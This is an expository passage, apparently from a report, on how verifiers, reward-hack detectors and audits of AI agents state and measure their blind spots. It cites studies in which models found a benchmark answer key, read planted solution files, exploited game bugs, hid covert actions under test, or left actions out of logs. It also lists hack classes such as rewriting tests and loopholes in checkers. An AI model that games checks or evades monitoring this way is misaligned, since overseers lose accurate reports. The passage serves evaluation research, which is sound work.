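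The vendor fills in a machine-readable file. Each set of claims lists the vendor, the tool and its version, the version of the CWE list, the programming language, whether the tool reads source code or compiled programs, and the date. It then lists each weakness with its number, its name and a "match accuracy" value. The vendor can add the names of the tool's own rules and a comment.

| Match accuracy | Meaning |
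|---|---|
| Exact | The tool's rules and the CWE entry concern the same weakness |
| CWE-more-abstract | The CWE entry is broader than the rules, and no closer entry exists |
| CWE-more-specific | The CWE entry is narrower than what the rules report, and the broader entries above it do not fit |
| CWE-partial | The CWE entry matches only in part but is the closest available |
| Not-covered | No rule looks for the weakness |
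| No-CWE-available | The rules find a weakness that the list lacks and, in the vendor's view, should include |
| Not-CWE-applicable | The rules concern something other than a weakness, such as coding style |
| Unknown | The writer, typically a third party, does not know how well the two match |
| No-claim | The writer makes no claim about the weakness |

The first four values describe how well two names match. A tool that misses most cases of a weakness can still have an "Exact" entry for it. The format has no field for an error rate, though a vendor could put one in a comment. MITRE accordingly describes the file as a statement of what a tool is intended to find.

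The format was meant partly to help specialised tools, which buyers might judge inadequate because they analyse a few weaknesses in depth and ignore most of the list. Buyers can use coverage files to choose a set of tools that together cover the weaknesses they care about, and testers can limit a comparison of two tools to the weaknesses that both are claimed to cover.

Scoring tools only on the weaknesses they are declared to cover can mislead, however. Suppose a test contains 100 flaws spread evenly over ten weaknesses. Tool A is declared to cover five of the weaknesses, and it catches 90% of their flaws and no others. Tool B is declared to cover all ten, and it catches 90% of the flaws in the same five and 40% in the rest. A scores 90% and B scores 65%, although A finds 45 flaws and B finds 65. Testers therefore need to report both what share of the weaknesses a tool is declared to cover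 and how well it does on those. Xin's contract matrix for mathematics verifiers keeps these two measures separate.

### What silence means

Vendors do not have to list the weaknesses that their tools do not cover. MITRE included "Not-covered" so that vendors could explain a gap "if they so choose". Any weakness that the file does not mention counts as "No-claim". The buyer cannot tell whether the vendor tested the tool on that weakness and saw the tool fail, never tested it, or did not think of the weakness.

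A sample file that MITRE published with the draft shows what a reader gains when the gaps are filled in. MITRE compiled it from information that vendors had put online and warned that it did not represent their official positions. The entries for Klocwork, a code analyser, mark three weaknesses as "Not-covered" and give reasons:

- Klocwork does not analyse the language PHP, so it cannot find a flaw specific to PHP.
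- Cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site, is hard to find without running the program. Each application has its own unwritten rules about which requests outsiders may influence.
- Missing limits on the use of resources require manual inspection.

A buyer can act on each of these gaps, for example by adding a tool for PHP or paying for a manual review. The entries for Coverity, a competing product, contain no "Not-covered" values, so a buyer can't learn about its gaps from them.

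The rules give vendors little reason to be candid. There is no penalty for leaving out a gap, while a vendor that lists one gives competitors something to quote and can look worse than a vendor that stays silent. False claims of coverage also carry little risk, because MITRE did not check them.

Vendors would have less reason to leave blanks if buyers treated every blank as a gap. They would then lose as many sales by staying silent as by admitting the gap, and admitting it would at least let them explain it. Buyers can bring this about by naming the weaknesses they care about and requiring an answer for each. MITRE's own example comes close to this, with an organisation that wants its code reviewed asking every bidder for a coverage file. But compulsory answers also give vendors more to gain from false claims, so buyers would need test results too.

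MITRE's *CWE Compatibility* describes a wider programme that reviewed products and registered them as "CWE-Compatible". The programme did not vet coverage claims either, and it ended on 16 April 2024. Makers now apply the criteria in MITRE's *Requirements and Recommendations for CWE Compatibility* (2023) to their own products.

The sample file also shows some practical problems. It lists Coverity's rule for infinite loops as "No-CWE-available", with an annotation that version 1.12 of the CWE list added an entry for them. Readers need to know which version of the list the vendor used to interpret such a claim, but MITRE left that field as question marks. The file also places a single Coverity rule for integer overflow under three weaknesses, each with a different match value, including "Exact" for division by zero. People using the same list can still disagree about which entry fits a rule.

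### Reward Reports

Coverage files describe what a tool looks for, but to judge whether it looks for the right things, a reader also needs to know what the developer wanted the system to do. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records this. It argues that the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, while those of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, so designers should start documenting their choices before they deploy the system.

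Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a template with six sections: basic details, the intent of the optimisation, the system's relations with institutions and the people it affects, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. On the objective itself, designers record

- the measures that make up the reward, and why they chose them
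- the measures they monitor but left out of the reward, and why
- known cases of reward hacking in the same field, and how the system avoids them
- how they measure each part of the reward, and when those measurements are valid
- how far tests before deployment justify conclusions about the deployed system.

The maintenance section gives a date for the next revision and lists events that should prompt an earlier one, such as a metric passing a safety limit. It also has a changelog where designers record what they changed and why.

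The changelog is the main difference from a model card, a document that describes a trained model and how it performs. Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why publishing a new card with each version would not be enough. First, the effects of a deployed system change as people respond to it and developers update it. Second, model cards do not record why designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it, or what evidence would show they were wrong. Third, people often use a model through an interface that stays the same while the developer changes the model behind it.

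Their example report, written with help from the system's designers, covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Users could rate each reply with a thumbs up or down, and Meta planned to use the ratings to improve the system. The report includes evidence on how consistent these ratings were, with paid raters agreeing with users on 70% of the replies users liked and 79% of those they disliked. But the field on how the reward is measured is empty, and the designers had published no schedule for retraining. The "known failure modes" section describes a safety filter and includes a warning about false or offensive replies, but contains no case of reward hacking.

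That field's wording may be part of the problem. It has designers explain how the current system avoids each known failure, so they have no obvious place to report a failure they know about but haven't fixed. Designers also answer in free text, without a shared list of failures, so readers can't compare two reports entry by entry.

### What a pass guarantees

Someone who sees only the word "pass" benefits from neither document. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, proposes Verification Autonomy Levels, which grade a verification scheme by what its verdict is able to guarantee. Three questions determine the level:

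1. Where does the condition that the verifier checks come from? It may come from the model under test, from a fixed rule based on the text of the problem, from an independent source such as a known answer, or from a system that can settle the question by calculation, such as an algebra solver.
2. What does a pass guarantee? It may guarantee correctness, meaning that every proposed answer satisfies the condition, or completeness, meaning that no valid answer is missing.
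3. If it guarantees completeness, does that apply to one property, a whole class of problems, or everything?

| Level | Source of the condition | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own judgement | Nothing |
| L1 | A fixed rule based on the problem, or a recalculation with no known answer | The output fits the rule or the recalculation |
| L2 | An independent reference known to be correct | The proposed answers are correct |
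| L3 | A system that can settle one property | No valid answer is missing, within a stated domain |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole class of problems | The same, for the whole class |
| L5 | Any property at all | Impossible to achieve |

In one of Yin's tests, the correct answer to a problem was the pair 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. A verifier that substituted 2 into the problem accepted the answer because it never tested 0. More careful substitution would not have caught the omission. The verifier had to find the full set of answers itself and compare it with the proposed set, which moved it from L2 to L3.

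When a reward-hacking detector flags a run, a person can look at the evidence, but when it returns "clean", users may conclude that the run contains no hack of any kind, which the detector cannot establish. Yin describes a security gate for AI agents that blocked every unauthorised action in its evaluation. When forged entries made up 10% of the confirmation records, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The evaluation had shown only that the gate stopped the attacks it was tested against.

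A verifier can be complete only within some domain, and Yin requires the verifier's maker to define that domain in advance by a test that anyone can apply to an input. For example, the maker could define it as "polynomial equations of degree four or less with real coefficients" but not as "whatever the solver can solve." The maker should also decide what the tool returns outside the domain, and testers should try inputs just beyond the boundary.

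The level does not measure accuracy. Yin classifies NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source set of checks in which a language model makes the judgement, as L0. In small tests, its check on user input blocked all 30 attempts at each of two attacks, while its check on output blocked none. A third check compares replies with known facts. When Yin switched on the setting for this check without enabling the check itself, it did nothing and gave no warning, and contradictory facts passed in all 30 runs. A statement of scope should therefore name the tool's configuration as well as its version.

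Different parts of one system can be at different levels. When a language model writes the Lean statements for a formal benchmark, the kernel's check of each proof is at L4, but the match between each statement and its original problem is at L0.

The evidence for the scheme is modest. Yin is the sole author of the preprint and assessed 11 of the 17 papers it surveys from their abstracts. Language models applying the refined procedure agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but with Yin at only 0.43 to 0.55. No independent human raters have tried the procedure. The case studies used one family of models. In mathematics, a system with the full set of checks solved 13 to 16 of 20 problems, while the model alone solved all 20.

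The survey also leaves out reward models, which Yin would place at L0 or L1. For these, and for detectors that rely on a language model, the level is mainly a sign that a pass guarantees very little, and an error rate is more informative. The three questions are still useful because a maker who answers them has to state what "pass" or "clean" means.

### When a model behaves differently under test

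An accurate verdict on test runs may still not apply to ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, reported by Anthropic in March 2026, in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Anthropic also examined internal activations for signs that a model recognised a test. It found them in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

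The evaluation differential measures the effect on behaviour. Let P_T be the average score for some behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D the average in contexts like ordinary use, with the same scoring in both. Then

ED = P_T − P_D

An overall average cannot show this difference. Suppose one model always cheats in tests and never in ordinary use, while another cheats half the time in both contexts. If half the runs come from each context, both models cheat 50% of the time on average, but the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

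Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that an auditor start from a specific safety claim and take these steps:

1. Quote the claim and put it in measurable form. This includes the behaviour, the scoring rule, the model version, the intended use and any limit on the rate.
2. Construct test-like and ordinary versions of the tasks. Ask people who do not know which is which to tell them apart, and list the cues that distinguish them.
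3. Collect other evidence that the model recognises tests, such as its written reasoning or, with the developer's cooperation, its internal activations.
4. Run the tasks in the ordinary contexts on the same model version and estimate the differential, with an interval for its uncertainty. Then remove the cues one at a time to see which ones matter.
5. Restrict the claim if necessary, and publish the original and restricted versions side by side with the reason.

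The restriction depends on the kind of claim.

| Original claim | Finding | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | The auditor saw it do X in a test | Preserved, for the test conditions |
| The model does X at a certain rate in use | The rate differs between tests and ordinary use | Weakened to a range or a one-sided limit |
| The rate in use is below a limit | The differential puts the rate in use above the limit | Withdrawn for ordinary use |
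| Any of these | The auditor cannot estimate the differential | Undetermined |

For example, suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs and its developer claims a rate below 10% in use. If other evidence puts the differential (the test rate minus the rate in use) at about −20 percentage points, the rate in use is about 25%. The test result seems to support the claim, but the auditor has to withdraw it.

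Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied the procedure only to published reports, so nobody knows how well it works in a live audit. One of their cases is training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert actions in tests. When the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested, covert actions rose again. An auditor following the procedure would restrict the claim of improvement to test conditions, but could not tell whether the rate of covert actions in actual use exceeds a safety limit, because the published report gives no usable limit.

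The hardest choice is what counts as ordinary use. A developer deciding this alone could choose contexts that keep the differential small, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want outsiders to be able to contest the decision. For tasks that exist only as tests, the claim is undetermined. Developers could also train a model to ignore the cues that auditors are known to use, or reword a claim to avoid withdrawing it. Publishing the original claim alongside the reworded one makes the change easier to spot, provided that readers notice the new claim is weaker.

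### A verdict of undecidable

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, deal with claims about what an agent did, such as "a person approves every external email". Before looking at any records, the auditor fixes four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. There are three possible verdicts:

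- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one genuine action within its scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing approval, the log that should contain approvals must be complete for that period.
- It is supported if the records demonstrably include every action within its scope and every one complied.
- Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

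One bad email contradicts the claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every email. Zhao and colleagues set three conditions for supporting it. Someone other than the agent must keep a record that would show any action the agent left out of its own log. An independent record must also show that a person approved the specific action, including details such as the recipient and attachment. Finally, the auditor must check separately that the log is complete, because a digital signature shows that nobody changed the entries but not that the log includes every event.

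The paper proves that these conditions are necessary, assuming that the independent record is accurate. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails in one case. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same two entries in both cases. The claim is true in the first case and false in the second, so no reliable rule can return "supported" or "contradicted". The paper also cites a preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's own software kept. Linking the entries cryptographically revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

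In an invented example, Zhao and colleagues apply the rules to one company's emails for March:

- One email has a confirmation from the agent's chat window, but the complete log of the company's authorisation server contains no approval for it. This contradicts the claim.
- The server's log for the hour of a second email was lost in a move between storage systems. Whether that email complied is undecidable.
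- In another case the agent's signed log shows three emails, while the mail gateway shows four. The fourth is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on real agents. The method also gives operators an awkward incentive, much like MITRE's treatment of silence, because an operator that keeps poor records will tend to get "undecidable" where one with good records would get "contradicted". The paper partly addresses this by reporting a lost log as a failure in its own right.

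Zhao and colleagues' rules are too strict for most detectors of reward hacking. They leave out statistical sampling, so a claim about every run requires evidence on every run. A detector that misses even 1% of hacks cannot provide that evidence, but it can support a claim about how common hacks are.

### A specimen coverage record

The record below is for Plover, a made-up detector that uses a language model to read transcripts of coding agents. Its results and list of hacks are also made up. The first part gives the details that apply to every entry.

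| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Plover 1.4, judge prompt 9, flags a run at a probability of 50% or more |
| Author and date | Plover's maker, 1 October 2026, with no outside check |
| List of failures | The maker's list of reward hacks, version 3 |
| Inputs | Complete English transcripts of up to 32,000 tokens; returns "no verdict" on anything else |
| Meaning of "not flagged" | Plover found no hack of a covered class; the run may contain other hacks |
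| Rule for "covered" | At least 50 planted cases, with the whole 95% interval for the catch rate above 70% |
| Source of test cases | Planted in the maker's own test environments; no comparison with customers' runs |
| False alarms | 12 of 400 legitimate runs, or 3% (interval 1.7% to 5.2%), version 1.4, 12 September 2026 |
| Reasons to revise | A new judge model or prompt, a hack outside the list, or training a system on Plover's score |

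The second part has an entry for each class of hack.

| Class of hack | Status | Evidence | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the tests or the checking program | Covered | Caught 94 of 100 planted cases (88% to 97%) | 1.4, 12 September 2026 |
| Writing the expected answers into the code | Covered | Caught 81 of 100 (72% to 87%) | 1.4, 12 September 2026 |
| Changing a timeout or other setting so that a test passes | Not covered | Caught 11 of 50 (13% to 35%) | 1.4, 12 September 2026 |
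| Any hack that leaves no trace in the transcript | Not covered | Follows from the design, since Plover reads only the transcript | 1.4, 1 October 2026 |
| Reading the answer key from disk | Untested in 1.4 | Version 1.3 caught 45 of 50 (79% to 96%) | 1.3, 3 July 2026 |
| Reporting only the most favourable random seeds | Untested | No planted cases yet | 1.4, 1 October 2026 |
| Anything else | No claim | None | 1.4, 1 October 2026 |

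If the maker had used MITRE's format and left out its gaps, the entries for timeouts and random seeds would both be blank. Here the reader can see that Plover failed on one and that nobody has tested the other. Version 1.3 did well on answer keys, but the maker has since changed the tool, and Ami and colleagues found that flaws fixed in Android analysers could return in later versions. The entry for answer keys therefore stays "untested" until someone repeats the test.

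The record gives no overall catch rate, because that rate would depend on the mix of hacks in the test. Zhao and colleagues report a similar problem with a rule for finding AI agents that have more access than they need. The access rule scored 0.654 across six data sources (on a scale from 0 to 1, where both misses and false alarms lower the score), but its scores on individual sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A rule that flagged everything scored 0.601 overall and did slightly better than the access rule on two of the six sources.

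The good results on planted cases would not raise Plover above L0 on Yin's scale, because a verdict on a new run still depends on a language model's judgement. The maker knows the right answer for each planted case, so the tests provide an estimate of how often that judgement fails.

Suppose a developer gives Plover 1,000 test runs. It returns "no verdict" on 150 because they are too long and flags none of the other 850. The developer can draw some conclusions about how many of the 850 involved a type of hack that Plover covers, but cannot report that all 1,000 runs are free of reward hacking.

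For rewritten tests, the low end of the interval means Plover could miss up to about 12.5% of cases. If two of the 850 runs had rewritten tests, the chance of missing both would be at most 0.125², or about 1.6%, so the developer can reasonably rule out two or more such runs, but Plover could have missed one. For answers written into the code, the miss rate could be as high as 28%. The chance of missing two is then up to about 8%, and the chance of missing three up to about 2%, so the developer can rule out three or more.

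These limits assume that real hacks resemble the planted ones and that Plover's misses are independent. The second assumption is doubtful when all the runs come from one model, because a model that has found a trick may use it many times, and if Plover misses it once it will probably keep missing it. The limits also apply only to those test runs. The rate of hacking in ordinary use is unknown without a comparison like the one Vishwarupe and colleagues propose.

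## Measuring what answer checkers get wrong

A list of the failures a tool covers does not show how often the tool catches them. Some researchers therefore want toolmakers to measure the limits they state, with a separate error rate for each class of case.

A single overall error rate is not enough to document a checker's blind spots. Xin starts from a figure published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face checked an answer key against itself with a standard scoring program, which accepted only about 94% of the answers. Hugging Face attributed the errors to problems in reading LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The figure doesn't show which answers the program rejected, so users can't tell how much the errors will affect their own problems.

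### Answers that are right by construction

To count wrong rejects, a tester needs answers that are certainly correct. Xin produced them by rewriting correct answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing 12/36 for 1/3. A verifier that rejects the new version has made a mistake, and nobody needs to judge the case by hand. To count wrong accepts, a tester can add 1 to a correct whole number, which makes the answer wrong, and check whether the verifier still accepts it.

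Xin started with 4,990 answers. Of these, 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in the mathematics problem collections that supplied the rest. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting, grouped into 14 classes, and ran the results through four verifiers, which produced 307,420 verdicts. Each check had a five-second limit, and Xin recorded crashes and timeouts separately from rejections.

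Some rewritings, such as "The answer is 7", have no single correct verdict, so a rejection counts as an error only if Xin's contract matrix lists that class of rewriting for the verifier. The verifiers can differ widely on rewritings outside their contracts. One accepted 75.1% of answers inside a LaTeX box, which many models use to mark their final answer, and another accepted none.

Two of the four verifiers are configurations of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library. One reads LaTeX and the other reads plain expressions such as 1/2. A third, from DeepSeek's mathematics models, converts both answers to a standard format and compares the text. The fourth is a cascade that compares the text, then the numerical values within a tolerance, and then the algebra.

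| Verifier | Correct variants within its contract | Share accepted | Verdict rate | Share accepted of all 31,266 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Three-step cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 41.7% |

Xin reports that acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% on identical inputs, but the contract matrix excludes different classes for different verifiers. The last column, calculated from Xin's results on the excluded classes, compares all four verifiers on the same variants. The spread is still large, but the string normaliser loses its lead because it rejected all 2,696 variants that contain sets or unreduced fractions. The within-contract figure suits a maker looking for bugs, while a user whose problems have sets as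 answers needs the figure in the last column. Xin also says that leaving out the synthetic answers preserves the order of the verifiers, but the normaliser then drops to 87.8%, just behind the cascade at 88.3%.

Writing a contract takes judgement, and the documentation for Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* gives some grounds for disputing Xin's. It requires LaTeX to be inside delimiters such as dollar signs, so bare LaTeX is arguably out of contract. For training rewards, it recommends stricter settings so that a model learns to write valid LaTeX, which makes some rejections deliberate. The library also uses both kinds of extraction by default, whereas Xin ran them separately, so perhaps neither row matches what most users get. The two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the variants, so the choice of settings matters a great deal.

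The cascade never rejected a correct answer. It fell short only because it returned no verdict on 3,967 variants. The string normaliser always returned a verdict and rejected about 4,080. Where both gave a verdict, they disagreed on only 0.4% of variants, so they must have failed on almost exactly the same answers, with the cascade crashing and the normaliser rejecting them. A developer who treats a crash as a rejection would see little difference between them on correct answers, but fixing the cascade requires a better parser, while fixing the normaliser requires a better comparison.

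Xin also split the failures by class. For Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of failures within the contract. For example, the verifier accepted the code for ½ but rejected the same code followed by a full stop. These failures should be easier for the library's maintainers to fix, since removing a stray character is much easier than parsing difficult formulas.

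However, the 93.0% depends on how many variants of each kind Xin generated. Whitespace and punctuation made up 15,704 of the 31,266 variants, and sets made up 634. The verifier rejected the two classes at almost the same rate, 37.2% and 37.5%. Sets account for only 3.8% of the failures because the test contained few of them. A developer whose problems mostly have sets as answers would see a very different split of errors, so the rate for each class is more useful to others than its share of the errors.

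### A wrong accept that begins at 10,000

Xin gave the verifiers 1,287 answers that were off by one. Three verifiers rejected all of them. The cascade wrongly accepted 16.0% overall, but these errors were all on problems with large answers. It accepted all 206 for which the correct answer was 10,000 or more and rejected all 1,081 for which it was below 10,000.

The cause is the cascade's second step, which accepts two numbers if they differ by no more than 0.01%. Python has a standard function for comparisons of this kind, called isclose, which measures the difference against the larger of the two numbers. With this tolerance it accepts a and b if

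|a − b| ≤ 0.0001 × max(|a|, |b|)

If the correct answer is N and the wrong answer is N − 1, the difference is 1 and the larger number is N, so the wrong answer passes if 1 ≤ 0.0001 × N, which means N ≥ 10,000. If the wrong answer is N + 1, the larger number is N + 1, so it passes if N ≥ 9,999. More generally, an error of size d passes once the correct answer reaches about 10,000 × d. For example, if the correct answer is 3,000,000, a verifier with this rule accepts any number within 300 of it.

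Other graders have the same limit. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, adapted from the official evaluation code for the Qwen2.5-Math models, calls isclose with the same tolerance. To allow for percentages, it also accepts answers that are 100 times too large or too small, so 50 passes when the correct answer is 5,000.

A maker who finds a pattern like this should publish the rule as well as the rate, because the rule holds for any collection of problems. The 16.0% rate depends on how many large answers were in Xin's test, and a collection with no answer above 9,998 would give a rate of zero.

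### How to read a zero

Xin found no wrong rejections among the 573 variants in one class, but the true rate could still be above zero. If a verifier wrongly rejects a share p of such answers, the chance of seeing no errors in 573 independent cases is (1 − p)⁵⁷³. That chance is 56% when p is 0.1% and under 2% when p is 0.7%.

Xin uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion. After zero errors in n cases, its upper end simplifies to

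3.84 / (n + 3.84)

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. For 573 cases this gives 0.67%, which Xin rounds to 0.7%.

| Cases tested, with no errors | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 573 | 0.7% |
| 2,062 | 0.2% |

In Xin's test of off-by-one answers, only 20 were for problems with a correct answer below 10. No verifier accepted any of these, but that result alone is consistent with a false-acceptance rate of up to 16%. For the cascade, the tolerance rule is enough to determine whether it accepts such answers.

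The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If a tester rewrites many answers in the same way, the variants tend to pass or fail together, so 573 variants may provide much less information than 573 unrelated answers.

A class with no verdicts needs an entry of "not available", as the first row of the table shows. The cascade returned no verdict on any of the 2,062 variants with unreduced fractions. Dividing its wrong rejects by the number of inputs would give a wrong-reject rate of 0%, with an upper limit of 0.2%. That would be among the best results in the test, even though the cascade accepted none of these correct answers.

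### Unrequested changes in agent tasks

Judging an agent that works inside software is harder, because the result is a changed database instead of a short answer. A correct run makes the requested change and leaves everything else alone. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026), whose company develops tools that check automated actions, tested whether the verifiers of two benchmarks detect runs that make an extra change along with the requested one. In AppWorld, agents use simulated everyday apps, such as a payment app. In WorkArena, they use ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage requests and equipment.

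Abrich took each benchmark's reference solution, which completes the task, and edited it by hand. Some edits left out work or entered a wrong value. Others added a change nobody had requested, for example by repeating the last action that writes data. A program ran the edited solution using the benchmark's normal actions, a separate check inspected the resulting data, and then the benchmark's verifier graded the run. A pass counted as a wrong accept only if the separate check had confirmed the fault, because repeating an action may change nothing, as when an agent likes a song that the user already likes.

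In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich's edited run sent one of them twice, and the verifier passed it. The verifier matched each new request to an expected share by recipient, so it merged the duplicate with the original, and it never counted the requests. Three published training methods that use this task would give the edited run full reward.

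Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. The verifiers passed 39 of these runs. In 33 of them the repeat caused no additional write, so Abrich leaves them unconfirmed. The other six were wrong accepts, three from the dinner task and three from a task that adds songs to a queue. The repeat added data in five templates, and the verifiers missed it in two. After Abrich added a check on the number of new records, the verifiers rejected all six duplicates and still passed the six correct runs.

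WorkArena guards against extra changes with a script in the web page that sets a flag if the agent changes a form field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich called the verifier once after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs that had filled in an extra field.

When the verifier ran after every field, the outcome depended on the type of field and the order. It caught all 12 runs that filled the extra field first and all four that filled a drop-down menu last. It passed all eight that filled a text field, or a field linking to another record, last. Abrich thinks this is because the browser reports a change to a text field only when the user leaves it, which for the last field happens on the click that submits the form. A repaired verifier that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct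 ones.

The verifiers did much better on omissions and wrong values. They rejected 252 of 261 such runs, and in the other nine the omitted field already had the right value by default. Abrich wrote every edit after reading the verifiers' code, so the contrast partly reflects where Abrich looked for errors. In AppWorld, the test's only unrequested change was a repeat of the last write, so other side effects remain untested.

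The zero counts of wrong accepts also cover fewer independent cases than they appear to. Abrich grouped the runs by template and edit, and in 107 of the 109 groups with more than one applicable run, every run received the same verdict. If the 48 tasks were independent, zero wrong accepts would put the upper limit on the wrong-accept rate at 7%, but counting the 16 templates instead puts it at 19%. The 19% limit is still not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because Abrich did not choose the templates at random.

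Of the 84 pairs of runs that Abrich planned for the WorkArena test after submission, 48 gave no usable result. In 27, the test's integrity check failed because WorkArena assigns each hardware record a new serial number, and in the other 21 the extra field was hidden or locked. Abrich reports these 48 pairs as unresolved. An earlier version of the paper counted nine hardware runs as wrong accepts, but Abrich withdrew them after finding that a bug in the test program had overwritten the serial number the verifier expected. No automatic step had flagged the bug, so anyone who uses a measured error rate is also relying on the tester's software.

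### Loopholes planted in games

Abrich planted faults in the runs, while Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in the environment and recorded whether agents used them. They added a simulated file system that the agent can browse to 21 text-based games, such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi. Every action passes through their software, which uses a fixed rule to flag the use of a planted loophole, so no person or language model has to review the transcript.

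The test covered 12 models and four kinds of loophole. Each model played each game in five sessions, three times in a row per session. The hack rate is the share of sessions in which the model used the loophole at least once.

| Loophole | What the agent does | Average hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Opens a file that contains the answer | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
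| Bug in the game | Exploits a fault in code that it can read | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| Opponent's instructions | Opens a file that contains the other player's prompt | 17.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| Opponent's input | Writes text that the other player will then receive | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

In Wordle, for example, the planted bug lets the game accept guesses that are too short and fill in the missing letters from the secret word. How often a model exploited one loophole poorly predicted how often it exploited another. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file, but it exploited a bug in 28% of sessions.

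The zeros come from small samples. The 11 games with a solution file had five sessions each, or 55 in total. With no hacks in 55 sessions, the upper limit on the hack rate is 6.5%. For any single game, with no hacks in five sessions, the upper limit is 43%.

The software records with certainty what an agent did, but not why. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. The prompts for these tests told agents they could use the file system and did not forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues think it more likely that the hacks are deliberate, because models often wrote that they were cheating and because a model that had hacked once in a session almost always did so again.

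The method also requires someone to write a suitable bug for each game, and the original game must have no bugs of its own, because the software flags only planted loopholes. Roth and colleagues measured how often models cheat, not how well detectors identify cheating. But a detector's maker could run it on the same transcripts and count the cheating it missed, without any dispute over which action triggered a loophole.

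### Whether constructed cases match real ones

Constructed cases show that a tool fails, but not how often its users will encounter the failure. Xin and Abrich both say this about their own results. This limitation is serious because most real errors may come from a class that the tester excluded.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) applied three scorers to the same 4,000 responses by the model Qwen3-8B to 500 problems. The first looked for a line beginning "Answer:" and compared the text, and it gave the model 18.55%. The second also looked for an answer in a LaTeX box and gave 78.15%. The third, Math-Verify, also compared answers algebraically and gave 96.35%. Most of the gap came from finding the answer in the response. Xin's main figures leave that step out, because whether a verifier should accept a boxed answer depends on its contract.

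Natural error rates also vary from model to model. Hugging Face used Math-Verify to rescore all 3,751 models ever submitted to its public leaderboard (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). The average score on difficult mathematics problems rose by 4.66 points, but the scores of DeepSeek models almost tripled, because they usually put their answers in boxes that the old scorer could not read. An error rate measured on one model's outputs can therefore be wrong for another model.

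Abrich looked for natural examples of the planted mistake in runs that AppWorld's makers had published. Of 249 runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the same call with the same contents, so agents do make this mistake on their own. All 29 failed their tests, nine of them at least partly because those tests count the requests. None of the 89 passing runs contained a repeat. The published runs do not include the two affected templates, so they don't show how often agents repeat requests on those.

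The rates that Roth and colleagues measured depend on their design choices, so none of them is the natural rate. In a separate experiment with Wordle alone, Qwen3.6 and Kimi K2.5 read the solution file in every session when the prompt gave its location and in none when they had to look for it. They also had to look for it in the main test, where the rates across the 11 games with a solution file were 12% for Qwen3.6 and 1.8% for Kimi K2.5.

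A developer can get round much of the difficulty by taking the error rate within each class from constructed cases and the frequency of each class from real outputs. The overall rate of wrong rejects is then

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where w is the share of correct answers that fall into a class and r is the verifier's error rate on it. Suppose that 2% of a model's correct answers have stray whitespace or punctuation and 1% are sets. Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction would then wrongly reject 0.02 × 37.2% + 0.01 × 37.5%, or about 1.1% of the correct answers, on account of these two classes. In Xin's test it rejected 20.1% overall. The 37.2% is itself an average over several rewritings, and the verifier may reject some of them every time and others never, so narrower classes would give a better estimate.

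The developer has to recount the frequencies whenever the model's style changes. *Scorer Choice* reports that after Qwen3-8B was trained to reason more briefly, the first scorer's result rose from 18.55% to 84.97%, while Math-Verify's fell from 96.35% to 93.00%. The trained model often wrote its answer on a plain "Answer:" line without a box, and Math-Verify could not read many of those lines. A version that also searched for the plain line recovered 3.23 points.

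## Measuring what audits for hidden objectives miss

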